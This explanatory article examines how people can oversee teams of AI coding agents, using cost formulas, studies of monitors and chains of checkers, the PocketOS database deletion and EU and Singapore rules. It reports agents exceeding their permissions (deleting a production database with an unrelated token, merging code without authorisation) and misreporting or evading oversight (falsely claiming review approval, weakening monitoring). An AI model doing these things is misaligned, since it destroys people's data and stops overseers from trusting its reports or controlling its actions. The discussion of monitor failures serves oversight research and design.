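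With Mythos Preview, the strongest of the five models, the team's program caught 16 or 17 fewer of the 28 sepsis cases than the single agent's program did, a gap of 59 percentage points. The gap was 36 points with Opus 4.7 and 35 with Opus 4.6, but only about five with Opus 4.1 and one with Sonnet 4.6.

In a second task, agents built a news recommender that had to weigh views against misinformation. Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at three points, while the other models' gaps ranged from 12 to 17. A company therefore can't predict how a team will behave from how the same model behaves alone or how a team behaves on another task.

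Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, in which members of a group fail to deal with a problem that each would have dealt with alone. Another Claude model read the transcripts and noted whether any agent had tested the whole program, noticed harm to patients or tried to fix it. With Mythos Preview, teams did all three less often than single agents. Coders tended to stay within their own modules even when they saw harm that a single agent would have acted on.

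The researchers then estimated how much of the gap these behaviours explained. Across the five models, single agents scored 24.1 points higher than teams on average. The gap fell to 18.4 points after adjusting for whether an agent had tested the program, to 16.8 after also adjusting for whether an agent had noticed harm, and to 3.9 after also adjusting for attempts to fix the harm. Together the three behaviours accounted for 84% of the gap. The last adjustment reduced the gap most, which suggests that leaving known problems alone did more damage than overlooking them.

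However, the model that labelled the transcripts knew how each run had turned out, which could have influenced what it looked for even though it had to quote evidence for every label. The behaviours also explained the gap less well for the news recommender, where they consistently accounted for part of it only with Opus 4.7.

### Why a safety lead helped when review did not

The researchers tried several changes to the team. The table compares four of them with the unchanged team on the sepsis task, averaged over the five models.

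| Change to the team | Gain in sepsis cases caught | Share of the gain explained by testing, noticing and fixing |
|---|---|---|
| Group chat for all nine agents | 12.5 points (not statistically significant) | 74% |
| Written safety specification | 15.2 points | 6% |
| Designated safety lead | 26.4 points | 76% |
| Specification and safety lead | 31.8 points | 62% |

The safety lead was one of the eight coders. The manager made it responsible for the safety of the whole system and allowed it to change any file. It therefore had a reason to test how the modules worked together and the authority to fix any problems it found.

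Adding review did not give any agent that combination. The researchers tried a separate reviewer for each coder, coders who reviewed one another, and the manager as the only reviewer. They tested each version with ordinary instructions and with instructions to consider the safety of the whole system, but none reliably closed the gap. Reviewers could approve a module or send it back, but they couldn't repair a fault elsewhere in the system, which may be why even those instructed to consider system safety helped little.

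Telling every coder that it was personally responsible for the whole system didn't reliably help either, nor did making coders report safety concerns to the manager. The group chat helped somewhat with the two strongest models on the sepsis task, but not reliably across models or tasks. The reporting result matters for escalation to people, because an engineer who receives only what agents report depends on some agent looking for the problem.

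For the specification, the manager wrote down the safety requirements before splitting up the task, and every coder received a copy. This barely changed how often agents tested the program or noticed harm, so it probably worked by making coders more cautious within their own modules. The specification alone helped only modestly, and not with every model. Combined with the safety lead, it brought teams into the range of single agents on the sepsis task, but Opus 4.6 teams remained eight points behind on the recommender.

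The approach also worked on ten consulting proposals, some for ethically dubious clients. With Opus 4.1, teams' proposals were less ethical than a single agent's, but adding an independent ethics lead raised the teams' ethics scores above the single agent's.

All the models were Claude models, and no person took part. The researchers treated the single agent's choice as the standard, which is debatable when two stated goals conflict. But the remedy is easy to try. In the migration, the engineer could make one coding agent responsible for making the converted modules work together, and let it edit all of them.

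### When each person brings an agent

The agents in those teams worked for one client. In *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026), each agent worked for a different person, and all of them had to share something scarce. The researchers compared these teams with a single agent that served everyone. With Claude Opus 5, the results in three of the four settings were:

| What people shared | Measure | One agent for everyone | One agent per person |
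|---|---|---|---|
| A computing budget | Share of the best possible value | 64% | 30% |
| A queue for releasing code | Share of the best possible value | 92% | 81% |
| A clinic's calendar | Urgent patients seen in time and displaced patients rebooked | 84% | 71% |

In the fourth setting, groups ordered food or booked trips together. One person in each group had a particular request, such as paying more than an equal share. A single agent honoured it about twice as often as a team of agents did.

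The agents in all these teams could send messages, so a lack of communication doesn't explain the gaps. With the computing budget, many agents never acted. When the model was GPT-5.6-sol, the share of agents that did anything fell from 82% in teams of four to 25% in teams of sixteen. With group bookings, the special request nearly always reached the agent that placed the order, but in a third to a half of cases that agent hadn't read the message before committing to the order.

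These problems needed different remedies. For the computing budget, adding an agent to lead the others and rank jobs by value made groups of four and eight outperform the single agent. At the clinic, firmer instructions to book urgent patients raised success to 95%. For bookings, Paliskara and colleagues reran episodes in which Opus 5 teams had ignored the request. When only a lead could place the order, 47% succeeded, hardly more than the 46% that succeeded with no change. Blocking the order until the agent had read its messages raised success to 73%.

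A lead can supply missing priorities, but if it hasn't read its messages, it makes the same mistake as any other agent. The rule about unread messages also requires no judgement from a model. The company could use a similar rule in the migration to block any deletion while a message from the legal department is unread.

### Do checkers share the blind spots of the agents they check?

A common objection to using agents as checkers is that they may miss the same things other agents miss. If two checks each miss 17% of harmful actions, 2.9% get past both when their misses are unrelated, but 17% do when they always miss the same actions. For agents built on the same model, the rate is probably somewhere in between.

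*Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* (monika_j and Hobbhahn, 2026) reports that monitors are now the main oversight of agents used inside AI companies, and that developers often build these monitors from their own models. Auto mode hides the agent's explanations from the classifier, which protects the classifier from persuasion but doesn't help if both models misunderstand what the user authorised.

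People aren't a fully independent check either. In Anthropic's study, auto mode missed 116 of the dangerous commands. If the testers' misses had been unrelated to auto mode's, the testers would have refused about 16 of them, but they refused only six. The commands that auto mode missed seem to have been hard for people to catch too. Requiring both to approve would have raised the share of dangerous commands blocked only from 89.0% to 89.6%.

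An agent may also evade a check on purpose. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) examined 8,600 real coding sessions and found severe evasion of monitoring in about 2% of them. Some agents in the study merged code without authorisation or falsely claimed that a review agent had approved their work. OpenAI has also reported that some of its agents weakened the company's monitoring of them. The engineer should therefore confirm approvals in the checker's own record, which the coding agents can't edit, rather than rely on a coding agent's report.

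Checking may also become harder. Monitors often read an agent's written reasoning as well as its actions, and the British government's AI Security Institute tests how well this works before new models come out. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor agents are weakening, some faster than the institute expected.

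In September 2026, Anthropic made the oversight of its agents one of three measurements it wants AI companies to publish. But how much activity a company monitors is only part of the answer, because a monitor can screen an action before it takes effect and still fail to recognise harm. If one in a million of the agents' billion monthly decisions were harmful and the monitors missed 17% of those, about 170 harmful decisions a month would get through even with every decision screened. monika_j and Hobbhahn therefore want independent evaluators to test separately whether monitors run everywhere, whether they would detect a rogue agent, and whether the monitors themselves can be trusted. Anthropic plans to give outside evaluators access to its systems and data.

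### Chains of checkers

If a person can't check a very capable agent directly, a weaker trusted agent might check a slightly stronger one, which would then check a stronger one still. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels et al., 2025) calls this nested scalable oversight. It models each check as a game between an overseer and a stronger opponent, and measures ability with Elo ratings, the rating system used in chess.

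A longer chain of oversight makes each step easier, because the overseer and the agent it checks are closer in ability, but it adds more steps that can fail. If each of five steps independently succeeded 90% of the time, the whole chain would succeed 59% of the time. A single step across the whole gap in ability would be better only if it succeeded more often than that. The best length therefore depends on how quickly oversight gets harder as the gap grows.

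For a total gap of 400 Elo points, the model gives these chances of success:

| Game | Chance that oversight succeeds |
|---|---|
| Debate | 51.7% |
| Mafia, a game of hidden roles | 13.5% |
| Finding a backdoor in code | 10.0% |
| Wargames | 9.4% |

In chess, a player rated 400 points below an opponent would score about 9% of the available points on average. The weaker side's chances fall further as the strongest agent gets stronger.

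These figures come from a model fitted to games, so they don't predict how often a lead agent will miss a coding agent's fault. In the migration, the lead agent and the coding agents may well run on the same model, which would make them equally able but more likely to miss the same faults. The figures still suggest that adding levels of checkers above an agent won't make it safe if each level is much weaker than the one it oversees.

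### What remains for the person

Someone still has to decide how cautious the checks should be. Suppose the coding agents in the migration take 10,000 actions, of which 20 are harmful. At Anthropic's published rates, the first stage alone would block about 850 harmless actions and miss one or two harmful ones. Both stages together would block about 40 harmless actions and miss three or four harmful ones. Using the first stage alone would stop about two more harmful actions but block about 800 more harmless ones. That could be worthwhile if the two actions would delete customer records, but hardly worthwhile if they would break a page layout.

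The engineer can set different rules for the two. Auto mode has a category of actions that the classifier never approves, and users can add to it. If she adds the deletion of customer records, they can be deleted only if she runs the command herself or switches auto mode off. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

She also has to find out what the checks miss, since a harmful action that the classifier allows never reaches her. She could examine a random sample of approved actions. If she finds no harmful action among 300, she can be about 95% confident that fewer than 1% of approved actions are harmful. Even then, almost 100 in 10,000 could be harmful, or almost 200 if she recognises only half of the harmful actions she sees. Random samples are good for judging routine work but poor at finding rare disasters, so she should examine every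 action that involves customer records.

Finally, she decides the escalated cases. At the rate in OpenAI's example, 10,000 actions would produce about three, few enough for her to investigate properly. At the same rate, a company like Anthropic would get about 10,000 cases a day if its agents took a billion actions a month. It would then need a team of people to decide them, or another agent to choose which cases people see.

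## What does each position cost, and how can one choose?

The engineer in the migration can review every module, review only those that agents escalate, or release everything unchecked. Reviewing takes her time and can keep agents waiting, and she may still miss faults or send back modules that were fine. A fault found late takes more rework, because other modules may by then depend on the faulty one. If she rarely works on the code herself, she may lose some of the skill she needs to judge it.

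The table compares the seven positions on these six costs. E marks an entry supported by at least one measurement, and R marks one supported only by reasoning.

| Position | Person's time | Agents' delay | Missed faults | False alarms | Rework after a fault | Lost skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direction | Low (R) | Only before the start (R) | High if used alone (R) | None (R) | High if the goal was wrong (R) | High if used alone (R) |
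| Plan approval | Low (R) | Short, but affects all agents (R) | High for anything the plan omits (R) | Moderate (R) | Low (R) | Moderate (R) |
| Action approval | High (E) | High (R) | High (E) | Low (E) | Low (R) | Moderate (R) |
| Monitoring | High (R) | None (R) | High (E) | Low (R) | Moderate (R) | Moderate (R) |
| Escalation | Low (E) | Low (R) | Depends on what triggers it (E) | Low to moderate (E) | Moderate (R) | High (R) |
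| Result review | High (E) | High (E) | Moderate to high (E) | Low (E) | Moderate (R) | Low (R) |
| Audit | Low if she takes samples (R) | None (R) | Every fault takes effect (R) | Low (R) | Very high (R) | High (R) |

Most of the evidence concerns action approval, escalation and result review. The last two columns are based entirely on reasoning, since none of the studies measured rework by position or followed the same reviewers long enough to see their skill decline. The measured entries come from very different tasks, so a company can't add up each row to find which position costs least and has to put its own numbers into a formula instead.

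### The cost of checking the migration

A simple version counts everything in hours of work:

total cost = time spent checking + missed faults × cost of each missed fault

Suppose 20 of the 400 modules are faulty, and each fault that reaches customers takes up 10 hours of the company's time. The engineer needs 5 minutes to review a module. If she reviews all 400, she catches 70% of the faults, or 50% if she gets tired. If she instead reviews only 40 modules that the agents escalate, which contain 12 of the faults, she catches 90% of those 12 because she has few modules to review and a reason to suspect each one. All these numbers are illustrative.

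| What she checks | Checking time | Faults missed | Total at 10 hours per missed fault | Total at 100 hours per missed fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 hours | 20 | 200 hours | 2,000 hours |
| Every module, 70% detection | 33.3 hours | 6 | 93 hours | 633 hours |
| Every module, 50% detection | 33.3 hours | 10 | 133 hours | 1,033 hours |
| 40 escalated modules, 90% detection | 3.3 hours | 9.2 | 95 hours | 923 hours |

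If each missed fault takes 10 hours to deal with, full review and escalation require almost the same total hours. But escalation takes 3.3 hours of the engineer's time and full review takes 33, so escalation is the better choice if she has other work to do. At 100 hours per missed fault, full review saves 290 hours compared with escalation, unless she tires, in which case it takes 110 hours more.

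Full review takes 30 hours longer than escalation and catches 3.2 more faults. It is therefore the better choice if a missed fault does more harm than losing 30/3.2, or about 9.4, hours. A tired engineer catches only 10 faults in a full review, fewer than the 10.8 she would catch through escalation, so for her full review is worse however much harm a missed fault does.

Full review can only be better than escalation if it detects a larger share of faults than escalation catches, which here is 60% × 90% = 54%. Real reviewers may not exceed that. In the experiments with planted faults, people caught 54% of wrong answers in one study and fixed 39% of hidden defects in another.

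The 90% catch rate for escalated modules may be just as optimistic. If the engineer caught only 54% of the faults in either case, full review would take 125 hours and escalation 139. The case for escalation therefore depends on her using some of the time it saves to review more carefully. At 15 minutes per escalated module, she would spend only 10 hours reviewing, and if she then caught 90% of the faults, the total would be 102 hours.

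She can also combine the two methods by reviewing the 40 escalated modules first, while she is fresh, and then the other 360. If she catches 90% of the faults in the first group and 50% in the second, the total is 85 hours, less than with either method alone. The second group takes her 30 hours to review and contains eight faults, which would add 80 hours if she missed them all. Reviewing it therefore saves time only if she catches more than 37.5% of them, which is close to the 39% in the experiment with hidden defects. If each missed fault added 100 hours instead of 10, she would need to catch only about 4%.

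### Costs the simple formula leaves out

False alarms make full review less attractive. If the engineer wrongly rejects one sound module in twenty, and each mistake wastes half an hour, she would reject 19 sound modules in a full review and waste 9.5 hours. Reviewing only the escalated modules would waste less than one hour. If each missed fault counts as 10 hours, the totals become 103 hours for full review and 96 for reviewing only escalated modules.

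Ten agents that never had to wait would convert 400 modules in 20 hours. In the queueing model, they need about 35 hours when the engineer reviews each module. Whether those 15 hours matter depends on what the company is waiting for. The delay may cost more than the review if customers can't use a new payment method until the migration is finished, but it costs nothing if the release has to wait for next week's meeting anyway.

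Lost skill is harder to measure, but the company can estimate the time needed to prevent it. If the engineer converts ten modules by hand to keep in practice, at two hours each, that adds 20 hours. Escalation would then no longer appear to take less time than a full review that kept her in practice. The company might still choose escalation with the added practice if it expects to run more migrations, where the skill would also be useful.

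### How good do the agents and the escalation have to be?

With a fault rate of 5%, reviewing a random module takes 5 minutes and saves an average of 5% × 70% × 10 hours, or 21 minutes. The review takes more time than it saves when the fault rate falls below about 1.2%, so a company could reasonably review less as its agents improve.

It needs evidence that they have improved, though. To be 95% confident that the fault rate is below 1.2%, the engineer would have to check about 250 modules without finding a fault, and that assumes she misses none. If a missed fault adds 100 hours of work, the threshold falls to about 0.12%, and she would need about 2,500 modules without a fault, but the migration has only 400. This project could therefore provide enough evidence to reduce review of page layouts, but not of payment code.

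Escalation has to be selective to be useful. In the example, 30% of the escalated modules are faulty, compared with 5% of all modules. If the agents escalated 40 modules at random, two would be faulty on average, and the total time would be 185 hours, barely less than with no check. At 100 hours per missed fault, the 40 escalated modules would have to contain more than 15 of the 20 faults for escalation to match a full review that detects 70% of faults.

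The engineer would learn little about how many faults the escalation misses by sampling the modules that weren't escalated. A random sample of 50 of those 360 modules would contain about one of their eight faults.

### PocketOS and the irreversible step

An average of 10 or 100 hours per fault makes sense for faults that someone can repair. An irreversible action may take only seconds, yet it can do far more damage than the average fault.

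PocketOS makes booking and payment software for car rental companies. On 24 April 2026 (Live Science, *'I violated every principle I was given'*), the coding agent Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the company's production database, which held its customers' live data. *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* (Leib, 2026) reports that the deletion took about nine seconds.

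The agent had been doing a routine task in a staging environment, a separate setup for testing, when it ran into a mismatched credential. It tried to fix this by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's data. The volume held the live database and its backups. The founder, Jer Crane, explains in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* that the agent looked for an access token and found one in an unrelated file. PocketOS had created the token to manage web domains, without realising that it could also delete production data.

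If the volume had been deleted through Railway's dashboard, which people use, there would have been 48 hours to undo the deletion. But the agent sent its request directly to Railway's API, which deleted volumes immediately and without confirmation, according to Abdelwahab in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*.

PocketOS fell back on a three-month-old backup and began rebuilding bookings from payment records, calendars and emails while its clients' customers arrived to pick up cars. The disruption lasted about 30 hours. Leib reports that Railway then recovered the data from a separate disaster backup within 30 minutes of its chief executive contacting Crane. Crane was an angry customer and Railway was defending its product, but they agree that the interface deleted the volume immediately and without confirmation.

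Most of the seven positions would not have prevented this:

- PocketOS had given direction in the form of written rules, which the agent later admitted breaking. The rule it quoted forbade destructive version-control commands, so it didn't literally cover a storage volume.
- Plan approval would have missed the deletion, because the agent came up with it during the task.
- Someone monitoring the agent would have had nine seconds to understand the request and stop it.
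- Result review and audit would have come too late.
- Escalation would have worked only if something had recognised the request as dangerous.

Action approval could have stopped the deletion if the agent couldn't bypass it. Crane wants destructive operations to require a confirmation that an agent can't complete, such as a text message to a person. That would help, but people also approve dangerous requests. Paid testers in Anthropic's study refused only 14% of them.

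Railway instead extended the 48-hour delay to its programming interface, so a deletion now becomes irreversible after two days rather than within seconds. The delay takes none of the person's time unless something goes wrong, and it works even if she wasn't paying attention when the agent acted. But someone has to notice the deletion within two days. Crane contacted Railway within ten minutes, so the delay would have saved the data.

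A token that could only manage web domains would have stopped the agent even if nobody was watching. Crane says Railway's tokens couldn't be limited by operation, environment or resource, while Abdelwahab says the company already offered tokens limited to one project and environment but didn't make the choice clear.

The engineer can use both kinds of protection in the migration. Suppose the agents delete the old customer records in ten batches, each deletion has a 1% chance of being wrong, and a wrong one loses the company 1,000 hours. The expected loss is 100 hours. Checking each request for 10 minutes would take her 1.7 hours, and even a detection rate of 14% would save 14 hours on average. Even a poor check is therefore worthwhile for a few irreversible actions, though not for thousands of harmless ones. If the company also keeps the old records for a month after each "deletion", a mistake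 she approves does little harm as long as someone finds it within that month.

### When should the reviews take place?

The engineer also has to decide when to review the work. In *Nonuniformity Principle in Human-AI Coworking*, Luo and Ding (2026) studied how to space a fixed number of reviews over a long piece of work. They conclude that the gaps between reviews should stay the same or grow as the work goes on.

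In this model, the agent drifts further from what the person wants the longer it works without a review, which favours spreading the reviews out. But at each review the person has to read everything produced so far, so later reviews take more effort, and this pushes the reviews towards the start. If reviews took no effort, the best gaps between them would be nearly equal.

For example, suppose the agents convert the 400 modules in ten batches and the engineer can review the work three times. The first batch after a review has an error of 1 unit, the second 2 units, and so on. Each review halves the errors in the batches since the last one. A review after batch *s* costs 0.6 × *s* units, since she rereads everything up to that point. The simplest version of the model then gives these totals:

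| Reviews after batches | Remaining error | Cost of the reviews | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | 29.5 | 3.6 | 33.1 |
| 1, 4, 8 | 11.5 | 7.8 | 19.3 |
| 2, 5, 8 | 10.5 | 9.0 | 19.5 |
| 7, 8, 9 | 16.0 | 14.4 | 30.4 |

With these numbers, the best schedule is 1, 4, 8, but the almost even one is only 1% worse. Schedules that crowd the reviews together at either end are much worse.

Luo and Ding tested five schedules on two ten-step tasks. In one task, an agent wrote the related-work sections of 40 research papers, and in the other it built ten web pages. Language models played the reviewers and also scored the results from 1 to 10.

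| Reviews after steps | Paper sections: quality | Paper sections: tokens read by the reviewer | Web pages: quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.93 | 0 | 4.36 |
| 1, 2, 3 | 4.86 | 511 | 6.21 |
| 1, 3, 6 | 4.94 | 819 | 7.74 |
| 1, 4, 9 | 5.06 | 1,122 | 7.04 |
| 2, 5, 8 | 5.01 | 1,180 | 7.56 |
| 7, 8, 9 | 5.05 | 1,797 | 6.58 |

The timing of the reviews hardly affected the quality of the paper sections. Scores for the five schedules differed by at most 0.2 points, about the size of the statistical uncertainty, but late reviews required 60% more reading than the highest-scoring schedule. For the web pages, late reviews and three reviews at the very start both produced clearly worse results than the best schedule.

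This is a weak test of the principle because only the 7, 8, 9 schedule breaks it. The roughly even schedule also follows it, since its gaps of two, three and three steps never shrink. The simulated reviewers also knew what the finished work should look like and never got tired.

The assumption that checking takes more effort as work accumulates may not hold in the migration either. Version control shows the engineer which lines have changed since her last review, so she doesn't need to reread the first batch to check the eighth. If she reads only new work, the best schedule under the model again has nearly even gaps between reviews. An early review still helps because she can correct a misunderstanding in the first batch before the agents repeat it in the other 360 modules.

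Luo and Ding's result is about when to review, so she can't use it to decide which modules deserve the most attention. For example, a payment module in the last batch still needs closer review than a page layout in the first.

### What do the rules already decide?

The formula includes only the hours the company loses. If an agent wrongly rejects a job applicant, the applicant suffers most of the harm, and a company that considers only its own losses may check too little. This is one reason laws and official guidance limit the company's choice.

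The European Commission's *Article 14* gives the EU AI Act's current requirements for overseeing high-risk AI systems. People must be able to oversee such a system effectively while it is in use, with measures that match its risks, autonomy and context. Overseers must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits and stay aware of automation bias. They must also be able to override or reverse its output and stop it safely with a stop button or something similar.

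Article 14 doesn't prescribe one of the seven positions. A stop button supports monitoring, and the power to disregard an output fits result review, but nothing in the article requires a person to approve every action. For remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces from a distance, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with possible exceptions for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum. As with two automated checks, the second person adds little if both people tend to overlook the same false matches.

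These requirements don't apply yet. They were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but an amendment that took effect on 27 July postponed them to 2 December 2027 for systems used in areas such as employment, education, credit assessment and critical infrastructure, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). For AI built into regulated products such as medical devices, the date is 2 August 2028. One reason for the delay was that the technical standards weren't ready. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, lists only one finished standard for high-risk systems, which covers quality management. An agent that converts ordinary business software would probably not count as high-risk, but one that screens job applicants would.

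The company that uses a high-risk system has its own duty to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, under the text reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 26 Obligations of Deployers of High-Risk AI Systems*. An engineer who is allowed to watch the agents but not to stop a release would lack that authority. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, argues that the Act puts too much of the responsibility for automation bias on the system's provider and doesn't adequately address design and context as causes. A provider can warn the engineer about automation bias, for instance, but it can't stop her employer from giving her 400 reviews in a week.

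Singapore gives more detailed advice. IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from the country's Infocomm Media Development Authority, suggests requiring human approval in four cases:

- high-stakes actions, such as editing sensitive data;
- irreversible actions, such as permanently deleting data or making a payment;
- unusual behaviour, such as choosing a delivery route twice as long as the median;
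- actions for which the user has asked to give approval.

If the system can't reach an approver, it should refuse the action. The framework also recommends fixed technical limits over written instructions for riskier actions. At PocketOS, the written rules failed, but a limit on the token would have worked.

IMDA advises companies to track how often people override agents and how quickly they respond, because few overrides or very short response times may mean people are approving without thinking. But few overrides, like Claude Code's high approval rates, don't prove carelessness unless the company also plants known faults to see whether people catch them.

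An international AI safety meeting that Singapore hosted in May 2026 also produced ten principles for managing the risks of agents. Under the tenth, on human oversight, people should make decisions at defined points, chosen by the action's risk, reversibility and sensitivity, because they can't approve every action in a long chain. Companies can relax approval as agents prove reliable, which is consistent with review becoming less valuable as the fault rate drops. Proving reliability can take a lot of evidence when a single missed fault is expensive, as the migration shows.

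The principle also covers agents that delegate to sub-agents or work across several organisations. Whoever operates the orchestration layer, the part of the system that assigns and coordinates the work, should maintain coherent oversight of the whole chain. If the company in the migration runs the lead agent itself, it has this responsibility, and can't leave oversight of the deletion of customer records to a coding agent's supplier just because that agent issued the command.

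It is less clear who operates that layer when a company rents the lead agent as a service. The supplier runs the software, while the customer sets the goal and grants the permissions. IMDA recommends settling such questions in contracts. It also recommends dividing duties within the company among the leaders who decide what agents may do, the product and security teams who build and protect the system, and the people who use it. For the migration, the contract could require the supplier to pass every deletion request to the engineer unchanged and to block the deletion until she replies. The company would have to make sure she has the time and authority to refuse.
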